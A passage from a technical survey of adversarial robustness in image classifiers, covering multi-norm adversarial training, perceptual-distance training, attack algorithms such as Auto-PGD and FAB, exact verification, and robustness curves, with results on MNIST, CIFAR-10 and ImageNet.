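The search algorithm and the loss also affected the ratio, even within one norm. Liang and colleagues explain that when the radius is larger than the distance to the nearest error, many different perturbations in the ball cause errors, and different algorithms tend to find different kinds. They argue that a network becomes robust mainly to the patterns it was trained on, which would explain why robustness in one norm transfers poorly to another.

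*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) develops an ℓ1 attack called SLIDE. The standard ℓ1 step changes only the input value with the steepest slope, which makes the attack very slow. At each step, SLIDE instead changes a chosen share of the values, those with the steepest slopes. When this share stayed fixed throughout training, the network overfitted and did not become robust in general. Drawing a new share between 0.5% and 20% for each attack solved the problem. The norm and radius were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from varying the share.

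Some of Liang and colleagues' own results count against the idea that adversarially trained networks learn to resist only PGD's patterns. They attacked an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack's version of PGD, and then with their own algorithm, whose perturbations vary more in sparsity. Accuracy was 80.92% under PGD alone and 80.77% when the successes of both algorithms were counted. For an ℓ∞-trained network the extra drop was 0.07 points. If the networks had learned to resist only PGD's patterns, other patterns in the same ball should have fooled them far more often. Once a network is trained well against perturbations in one ball, an attacker seems to gain much more from perturbations outside that ball than from different patterns inside it.

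### The MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues also tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with ℓ2 attacks. The MNIST network, trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, stayed fairly accurate under PGD even at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5. They remarked that perturbations of this size could confuse a person.

In hindsight, the result was too good to be true, because a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 can be only 3.96 apart, which is less than the budget of 4.5. A year later, Schott, Rauber and colleagues reported in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that the defence was highly susceptible to ℓ2 perturbations. It was also less robust than undefended networks against attacks that change as few pixels as possible.

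Tramèr and Boneh found out why by training a similar network and attacking it with several methods. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test digits at radii of 0.3 (ℓ∞), 2 (ℓ2) and 10 (ℓ1). Under "All attacks", a digit counts as correct only if every attack in that norm failed.

| Trained in | Clean | ℓ∞, all attacks | ℓ2, PGD only | ℓ2, all attacks | ℓ1, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
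| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 78.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 74.7% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |

The ℓ∞-trained network appears very robust in ℓ2 when attacked with PGD, but its true ℓ2 accuracy is hardly better than that of an ordinary network. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and no gradients, lowered the accuracy most, reducing it to 14.0% alone.

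The cause lies in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that their network used only three of the layer's 32 filters, and that each passed on only the part of a pixel's brightness above a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh put the thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a value of 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 cannot raise these above the lower threshold, so the filters are an excellent defence against that attacker. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 16 background pixels to 0.5, which switches the filters on. But each filter's slope is zero below its threshold, so the gradient PGD follows does not indicate which pixels to raise.

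The ℓ2-trained network was slightly less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained one under ℓ2 PGD (74.7% versus 78.1%), but over six times as accurate under all the attacks together. If ℓ2 training had produced the threshold filters, the training loss would have been lower and the network much worse. Low loss against the training attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when the attack takes many steps.

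Some researchers described the MNIST network as overfitted. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, since the network resisted ℓ∞ attacks, as Mądry and colleagues had trained it to do.

### Transfer between norms on photographs

CIFAR-10 networks do not seem to learn the same trick, and some of their robustness carries over to other norms. Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a small network (a ResNet-18) in each norm for *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later reported AutoAttack results for these networks in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021). The last column gives the union accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

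| Trained in | Clean | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 22.7% | 63.1% | 23.6% | 18.4% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network comes within six points of the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy, even though its training guarantees almost nothing at that radius. Under ℓ1 attacks, it loses most of its accuracy. The ℓ2-trained network is also weak against ℓ1 attacks, and the first tests understated this weakness. Maini and colleagues had measured 46.6% accuracy, about twice the AutoAttack figure.

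The ℓ1-trained network did reasonably well against the ℓ1 version of PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under other ℓ1 attacks, so the problem is probably the training attack, not the norm. Using SLIDE and a larger network, Tramèr and Boneh trained an ℓ1 network that kept 66.2% accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 7.8 and 53.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Their ℓ∞-trained network scored 71.0% in ℓ∞ but only 16.4% in ℓ1, so in this experiment ℓ1 training transferred to ℓ∞ far better than the reverse.

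*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models in several norms. Their accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. For ℓ∞-trained models, the worst norm was consistently ℓ1. A high rank on an ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore little evidence of robustness to attacks that change a few pixels heavily.

### When robustness in two norms conflicts

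For linear classifiers, the dual norm explains why defending against attacks in one norm can weaken the defence against attacks in another. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on some data every classifier, linear or not, faces this trade-off.

Their example has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all the weak features has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

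An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature to point to the wrong class but can hardly move the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can hardly change the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that uses only the weak features resists the ℓ1 attacker.

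No classifier can resist both attackers. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input from class +1 so that its weak features indicate −1 while its strong feature still indicates +1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input from class −1, the result also has a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. The two kinds of altered input follow the same distribution but have different true labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies against the two attackers can therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

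The theorem shows that a conflict is possible but gives little indication of how severe it is for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh stress that such distributions are much simpler than real data. When they trained networks on both norms using CIFAR-10, they found a conflict of a few percentage points.

### Training on several norms at once

A defender who expects attacks in K different norms has K perturbation sets, S₁ to S_K, each with its own radius. Tramèr and Boneh propose two objectives. The first takes the average over the norms:

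minimise over θ: E [ average over i of (max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in Sᵢ) ].

The second takes the maximum:

minimise over θ: E [ max over i of (max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in Sᵢ) ].

The maximum objective is the ordinary worst-case objective with S as the union of the K sets. During training, the defender runs one attack per norm. The average objective uses all K altered images in the update, while the maximum objective uses only the one with the highest loss. Either way, finding the perturbations takes about K times as much computation as finding them for one norm.

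A union of balls could also be used with the distance objective. A defender could divide each norm of a perturbation by the radius of that norm's ball and take the smallest result, which is at most 1 exactly when the perturbation lies in the union. This measure is not a norm because it can violate the triangle inequality, meaning that the combination of two perturbations can measure more than the two measures added together. The multi-norm experiments described here all minimise a loss instead.

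Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, place a whole range of objectives between the average and the maximum. Each norm i gets a weight wᵢ. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the attacker chooses them along with the perturbations δᵢ so as to maximise

Σ wᵢ L(θ, x + δᵢ, y) − (c/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)².

The second term penalises unequal weights, with a strength c that the defender sets. If three attacks reach losses of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4, then c = 3 gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With c = 0.5, the third attack gets all the weight, as under the maximum objective. As c grows, the weights approach equality, as under the average objective. Wang and colleagues report that training with learned weights takes only 1.15 times as long as training with either simpler objective.

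Maini and colleagues keep the maximum objective and improve the search. A separate attack for each norm searches only that norm's ball. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), uses all the norms to build a single perturbation. From the current δ, it tries one step in each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. One search can therefore begin with a change to a few pixels and end with a small change to all of them.

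### What the multi-norm objectives achieve

The following CIFAR-10 results use the same type of network, radii and AutoAttack evaluation as the earlier table.

| Objective | Clean | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6% | 40.7% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| Maximum, with MSD | 81.1% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
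| Learned weights | 81.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% | 46.2% |

Training in one norm gave a union accuracy of at most 18.4%, and every multi-norm objective improves on this by a large margin. The accompanying drop in single-norm accuracy can be small. Compared with the ℓ∞-trained network, the multi-norm network with learned weights loses 0.9 points in ℓ∞ and 1.8 points on clean images, and gains almost 39 points in ℓ1. It is slightly more accurate in ℓ2 than the ℓ2-trained network, but its clean accuracy is 8.7 points lower.

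These networks have no good ℓ1-trained counterpart, so the table cannot show how much accuracy they lose against ℓ1 attacks. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, which does allow that comparison, a network trained with their maximum objective reached 65.7% in ℓ∞ and 62.5% in ℓ1, while networks trained on each norm alone reached 71.0% and 66.2% respectively. Its union accuracy was 61.1%, only slightly below its 62.5% in ℓ1, so most images it classified correctly under one kind of attack were also classified correctly under the other. The network labelled every training image correctly, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that it may have memorised more because it failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

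The plain maximum objective does worst in the table, although in theory it is the one that matches the union. This is likely because it depends on the strength of each attack. If the ℓ1 attack used in training is weak, it rarely produces the highest loss, so the network gets little training on ℓ1 perturbations. The low ℓ1 accuracy of 36.0% fits this explanation, as does the fact that Maini and colleagues had to give the ℓ1 attack extra restarts to make the maximum objective work reasonably well on MNIST.

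On MNIST the order of the two simple objectives is reversed. Under the strongest combination of attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, union accuracy was 28.8% for the average, 34.3% for the maximum, 54.8% for MSD and 58.3% for learned weights. Networks trained with the two simple objectives often learned threshold filters again and were vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. Both objectives were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for the maximum objective gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of the settings for MSD gave a union accuracy above 50%.

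Schott and colleagues took another approach to MNIST, without adversarial training. Their network learns what each digit looks like and classifies an input by comparing it with what it has learned. According to figures that Maini and colleagues quote, it kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. A version that first turns every pixel black or white had the opposite weakness, keeping 77% under ℓ∞ attacks but 39% under ℓ2 attacks.

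The union accuracy also depends heavily on the relative sizes of the radii the defender chooses. In the CIFAR-10 table, it almost equals the ℓ∞ accuracy for three of the four objectives, so nearly every image that fails under any norm fails under ℓ∞. A smaller ℓ∞ radius or a larger ℓ1 radius would change which norm determines the union accuracy. The defender must still choose the radii when the weights are learned. When Wang and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ radius at 0.2 on MNIST and raised the ℓ2 radius from 1 to 4, the weight on the ℓ2 attack grew. The weights depend on the radii the defender has chosen and contain no information about which radii a real attacker will use.

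### Multi-norm training since 2024

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to run several attacks per image. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each batch, so a training step needs only one attack. *RAMP* (2024) reports that defences requiring less computation can have good clean accuracy but do no better in union accuracy than methods that use the strongest attack every time.

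Union accuracy has risen slowly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each input. The table compares it with MSD and ERMC, another recent method.

| Method | CIFAR-100, union | ImageNet-100, union |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 15.21% | 35.84% |
| ERMC | 15.86% | 37.52% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* | 18.23% | 39.65% |

The new method leads on both datasets and also has the highest clean accuracy of the three on ImageNet-100, at 73.58%. But MSD, from 2019, is still within four points of the new method. These comparisons show no gains like those from data and scale that raised ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74%.

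Results from different papers are hard to compare because the radii vary. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on the weights to an existing multi-norm method, reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of radii. The ℓ1 radius is 12 in both sets, but the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii are 2/255 and 0.5 in the first and 8/255 and 1.5 in the second. The attacker in the second set is much stronger, since it can make ℓ∞ perturbations four times as large.

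The meaning of "union" also varies between papers. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. A network with 60% accuracy under one attack and 20% under the other would score 40% by this definition, but it can classify at most 20% of the images correctly under both attacks. The average therefore hides the weakness in one norm that multi-norm training is meant to remove.

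### Training in a perceptual distance

Listing norms is one way to widen the perturbation set. A more ambitious way is to replace the norms with a measure of how different two images look. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this with a distance called LPIPS, which compares how another neural network responds to the two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of values inside the layers of a network such as AlexNet when x is the input. If the network responds to two images in similar ways, the distance between them is small, even if many pixels differ. The training objective is still the worst-case loss, but S now contains every image within a chosen LPIPS distance. The paper concludes that this set closely approximates the set of all changes that people do not notice, and that the resulting defences generalise to attacks that training did not include.

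Liang and colleagues tested this claim on a network trained with LPIPS at a radius of 0.5 on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. They first attacked it at the same radius. The table shows the share of images for which each attack found an error without exceeding the radius. The first three attacks come from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*.

| Attack | Using cross-entropy | Using the logit margin |
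|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 3.5% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 25.5% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Liang and colleagues' algorithm | 93.6% | 100% |

The strongest attack reduced accuracy to zero. On a sample of 85 images, the nearest error was always much closer than 0.5, and Liang and colleagues conclude that this radius is too large to be reasonable. The results also show that the inner problem is much harder with a complicated distance, since the four attacks range from 3.5% to 93.6% on the same network with the same loss.

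Although the network failed at the training radius, some of its robustness transferred to two norms in which it had not trained. Its accuracy was 75.0% on clean inputs, 40.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 4.7 and 45.1% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.016 (about 4/255). This transfer supports part of the original claim.

Liang and colleagues object that the same perceptually trained network fell to 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack of radius 1,200, as did an ℓ2-trained network. But this test cannot show which network is more robust, because the radius was large enough to defeat both completely. By their own estimates, the perceptually trained network's median ℓ1 distance to an error was about 390, so the radius was about three times what a typical image required.

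Their estimates for a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network are more useful, though they cover only 88 images. The median distance to an error was at most 0.88 in ℓ2, 6.4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.3 in ℓ1, so at least half of the images failed at the usual radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1. Perceptual training gave this network some protection in each norm, but not enough to replace training in the attacker's norm.

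Liang and colleagues also object that the LPIPS attacks used in perceptual training have sparsity ratios much like those of ℓ2 attacks. This may be why ℓ2-trained and perceptually trained networks have similar accuracy against several other attacks. When they replaced the ℓ2 norm in the LPIPS formula with the ℓ1 norm, the perturbations changed. A defender who adopts a perceptual distance therefore still has to choose a norm and a radius, and also the network φ.

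### Rotations and mixed attacks

Some attacks, such as small rotations and shifts of an image, lie outside any norm ball that a defender is likely to consider. Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network kept 5.9% accuracy against the worst combination, and training in ℓ∞ at 4/255 raised this only to about 9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83% accuracy against them but had 0% against ℓ∞ attacks.

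Training against both attacks helped a great deal. With the maximum objective, 65.7% of the images survived both, while the ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone. As with the norms, the defender loses a few points of accuracy against each attack but gains protection against an attacker who picks either one.

An attacker can also combine perturbation types, for example by rotating an image by half the allowed angle and then adding ℓ∞ noise of half the allowed size. The combination is in neither perturbation set. Tramèr and Boneh attacked networks trained with the maximum objective, letting the attacker divide the budget between the two types in any proportion.

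| Dataset and attacks | Either attack | Any mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two norms helps the attacker little. Against a linear classifier it does not help at all, because the mixture shifts the score by a weighted average of the two attacks' separate shifts, which cannot exceed the larger one. The small drop in accuracy for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 suggests that the CIFAR-10 network behaves almost linearly near its inputs. This argument does not apply to rotation, which does not add a vector to the image, and mixing rotation with noise lowers the network's accuracy by 10 to 21 points.

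A defender who trains against a union of norms therefore no longer has to guess which of the listed norms an attacker will use, and mixtures of those norms do little extra damage. The defender still needs a radius for each norm, and an attacker can still do serious harm by finding a kind of change that is missing from the list or a new way to combine two that are on it.

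## Measuring robustness: accuracy at a fixed radius or minimal distance

After training, the parameters θ are fixed, so the tester solves only the attacker's half of each objective. In a fixed-radius test, the tester searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that gives the highest loss on an image, and counts the image as robust if the search finds no error. In a distance test, the tester searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and records its size. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so published scores depend partly on the solver.

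### Searching within a radius

Most fixed-radius tests use some version of PGD. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* points out that ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and does not adjust to the number of remaining steps or to stalled progress. The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a longer run adds little.

Auto-PGD, the "improved PGD" of the earlier comparisons, adjusts its step size during the run. It starts with a step size of twice the radius and checks progress at set points, the first two of which are steps 22 and 41 in a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This schedule lets it explore the ball with large steps before refining the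 result with smaller ones.

The choice of loss matters more. If a network multiplies all its logits by 1,000, its answers and its nearest errors stay the same, but the softmax value of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. Auto-PGD can instead use the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

DLR = −(true-class logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

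If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, this is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all three logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. Across 43 ℓ∞-trained networks, fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Adapting the step size lowered it to 54.00%, changing the loss lowered it to 50.47%, and doing both lowered it to 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, the minimal-distance attack FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. When its developers used it to retest over 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases.

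### Searching for the nearest error

The distance problem has a simple objective but a difficult condition, since the perturbed image has to cross a curved boundary. Penalty methods move the condition into the objective. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, describe the version by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises

distance + c × shortfall,

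where the shortfall is how far the logit of a chosen wrong class lies below the highest other logit, or zero once it is on top. Suppose the shortfall is 1 at the original image and drops by 2 for each unit of distance. Leaving the image alone then costs c, and moving to the boundary costs 0.5. If c is below 0.5, the cheapest choice is the unaltered image and the attack finds nothing, so the tester has to try several values of c. Liang and colleagues note that penalty methods do not guarantee an answer that actually causes an error.

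Another approach repeatedly replaces the curved boundary with a flat one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which repeats four steps.

1. It treats the scores as linear near the current point and uses the distance formula for linear classifiers to find the closest wrong class.
2. It finds two points on that class's flat boundary, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original image, keeping all pixels in their valid range.
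3. It moves to a weighted average of the two, or slightly beyond it to help cross the true boundary.
4. If the network misclassifies the new point, FAB records the distance and goes a tenth of the way back towards the original image before continuing.

At the end, a short search along the line to the original image moves the closest misclassified point found even closer to that image. An older method, DeepFool, uses only the point nearest to the current one in step 2, so it reaches a misclassified point quickly, but nothing keeps it near the original image. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it. A single run also gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

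### Failed searches and certificates

When an attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the minimal distance d(x). An attack that misses the nearest error therefore overstates d(x), and one that misses every error within ε overstates robust accuracy. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation up to some size causes an error, so that size is a lower bound on d(x).

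For small networks the two bounds can meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) exploit the fact that a ReLU network is linear when the set of active units is fixed. Their verifier first finds the units that cannot switch within the ball, then gives each remaining unit a binary variable and searches the combinations with an optimiser. The table gives robust accuracy for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for the ℓ∞ radius in its row.

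| Radius | PGD estimate | Exact value | Earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the largest radius, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and the earlier certificates understated it by more than thirteen. PGD was most likely to miss an error when the distance to the nearest one was close to the radius.

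These networks were unusually easy to verify because their training minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the network trained for radius 0.1, only 121 of the 4,804 units remained undecided for a typical image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. A PGD-trained network of the same design had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds per image. For that network, the verifier ran out of time on some images, so robust accuracy is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%.

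Certified distances can be even looser. On small MNIST networks without special training, the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance. A low certified distance may therefore result from a weak proof method rather than a weak network.

A verifier that can always decide whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius can also find the minimal distance by binary search over the radius. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex this way on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, searching for the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes for ten digits. Only 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches finished. On those, the penalty attack came within about 12% of the shortest distance on average, but in many instances the true distance was 30% or 40% shorter. In these instances the attack had reached a local minimum, and random starting steps did not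 help much.

They also measured how PGD training affects the minimal distance. Across the 35 searches that finished for both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network, the average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Minimising the worst-case loss at a fixed radius therefore increased the distance to the nearest error. No future attack can overturn this result, but it covers only a few digits and a tiny network.

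Computing the exact minimal distance is harder than determining exactly whether a network is robust at one radius, because no radius limits the region to search. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could handle the ℓ1 distance problem only for its smaller MNIST networks. Verification tools now have an annual competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of benchmarks. The RobustBench rankings, however, are still based on attacks.

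### How much the solver matters

Auto-PGD and FAB stop after a preset number of steps. Liang and colleagues ran both for longer and found that the default limit often ended the search too early and that the number of steps needed varied between images. Their solver, PWCF, stops when small changes no longer improve the objective and the constraints hold to within a tolerance.

PWCF adapts a general-purpose optimiser that can handle functions with kinks and almost any distance measure. The main difficulty is the number of constraints, since each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a lower and an upper limit. PWCF collects all the violations of these limits into one vector and requires its norm to be zero, which replaces thousands of constraints with one. It runs briefly from ten random starting points and continues from the most promising one.

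The next table compares the average distances that FAB and PWCF found on adversarially trained networks, using 88 CIFAR-10 images and a similar number from the 100-class subset of ImageNet. Shorter distances are better, because both attacks can only overestimate the minimal distance, apart from small errors due to PWCF's tolerance.

| Dataset | Norm | FAB | PWCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 |
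| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| ImageNet subset | ℓ1 | 435.4 | 408.1 |
| ImageNet subset | ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet subset | ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The choice of solver hardly affects the minimal distances found in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but it matters a good deal in ℓ1. On CIFAR-10, the median ℓ1 distance was 10.50 with FAB and 7.29 with PWCF. At an ℓ1 radius of 9, robust accuracy would therefore be at least 50% based on FAB's distances and at most 50% based on PWCF's.

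PWCF also misses errors, as a check by Liang and colleagues shows. They measured the distances of 60 CIFAR-10 images in two unusual norms, ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, then ran PWCF's fixed-radius search at 0.8 and 1.2 times each image's distance. With perfect searches, PWCF would find no errors at the smaller radius and an error for every image at the larger one.

| Norm | Survived at 0.8 × distance | Survived at 1.2 × distance |
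|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

If the fixed-radius search finds an error within 0.8 times an image's measured distance, the distance search overestimated that distance by at least 25%. If the fixed-radius search finds no error within 1.2 times the measured distance, it missed the one that the distance search found. Each search failed on some images that the other handled correctly, which is a good reason to run both.

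PWCF takes about ten times as long as Auto-PGD in fixed-radius tests. In distance tests it is usually faster than FAB.

### Whether to report distances

Liang and colleagues argue that minimal distance is the better measure of robustness. They found no rigorous justification for the usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, and they note that which of two networks has the higher robust accuracy may depend on the radius. Minimal distances also show which images are easiest to attack.

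Every distance they measured in their perceptual experiment was below the radius of 0.5 from earlier work, which supports the first point. Measuring distances first would therefore have shown that the radius was too large and that the attack that succeeded on only 3.5% of images was weak.

They also argue, less convincingly, that distance is more reliable because the minimal distance is one number however many errors a ball contains. In a fixed-radius test, an attack only has to find one error anywhere in the ball, but to measure the minimal distance it has to find the nearest. If the nearest error is at 3/255 and an attack finds one at 6/255, the measured distance is twice the true one, but a test at 8/255 still correctly shows that the image is not robust. Fixed-radius results are unreliable mainly for images whose nearest error is close to the radius.

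Some defenders also have a good reason to measure accuracy at a fixed radius. If a camera system rejects any image in which a pixel differs from a reference by more than 4/255, the defender needs to know what share of images the model still classifies correctly under any change up to 4/255. Robustness to larger changes adds no protection, and certifying robustness at one radius is easier than computing the exact minimal distance.

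An average distance can badly mislead such a defender, because very robust images can offset unprotected ones, as in the ℓ2 experiments by Ding and colleagues. Liang and colleagues recommend using distances for individual images, which avoids this problem if the tester reports their whole distribution.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows the distribution of minimal distances by plotting robust accuracy against radius. With only a fixed-radius attack, a tester can search for the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds on each image, as Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) did in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 16 defences with 15 attacks and found that which of two defences was more robust could depend on the radius.

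The ranking of defences could also change with the number of attack steps, so they drew a second curve of accuracy against steps or queries. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps resists that attack longer than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, but both have errors within the radius. The second curve measures the attacker's effort, so it should not replace the first.

The shape of a curve can depend on the norm. But for a linear classifier, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proves that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, because the distances in two norms differ by the same factor for every input. With the weights (3, −4), for example, every ℓ2 distance is 7/5 of the ℓ∞ distance. Because this factor depends on the weights, changing the norm can still reverse the ranking of two linear classifiers.

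With a curved boundary, the factor varies between inputs. One of the paper's examples has two features and the parabola x₂ = x₁² as its boundary. The points (0, −1) and (1.21, −0.46) are both at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the parabola, but their distances from it in the other norms differ.

| Point | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

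If half the inputs are at each point, the ℓ2 curve drops from 100% to 0% in a single step at 1. The ℓ∞ curve drops to 50% at 0.71 and to 0% at 1, and the ℓ1 curve drops to 50% at 1 and to 0% at 1.41. Stretching the radius axis can't turn the ℓ2 curve into either of the others, because they have two steps and it has one. A tester who has only the ℓ2 curve therefore has to measure the curve for any other norm separately.

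### Ensembles of distance attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing AutoAttack's score at one radius with a curve from several distance attacks. They started with seven attacks, covering ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. One is a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its radius after finding an error and expands it after failing to find one. For each image, they kept the shortest distance that any attack found. The curve of these distances is their attack frontier.

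Running every attack takes too long for routine use, so they looked for smaller combinations that come close to the frontier. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The algorithm produced ensembles for each norm with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

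Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. Of the 30 defences, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. The table counts the held-out defences on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard radius | Average advantage at standard radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
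| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The whole-curve comparison favours the new method. The frontier it uses comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten radii with straight lines. The comparison at the standard radius is more independent. The ensemble is clearly stronger there in ℓ2, lowering one ImageNet network's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%, but AutoAttack remains slightly stronger in ℓ∞, the most common setting.

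The two methods also differ in how many queries they need. AutoAttack uses few queries on images it fools quickly, so it needed only 195 per image on a CIFAR-10 network with no ℓ∞ robustness at the standard radius. On one of the most robust networks it needed 6,691, while the smallest ensemble reached the same robust accuracy of 67.8% with 4,000. The ensemble's queries cover every radius, but AutoAttack has to run again for each point on a curve. These figures exclude the one-time run of the whole pool on the reference defences.

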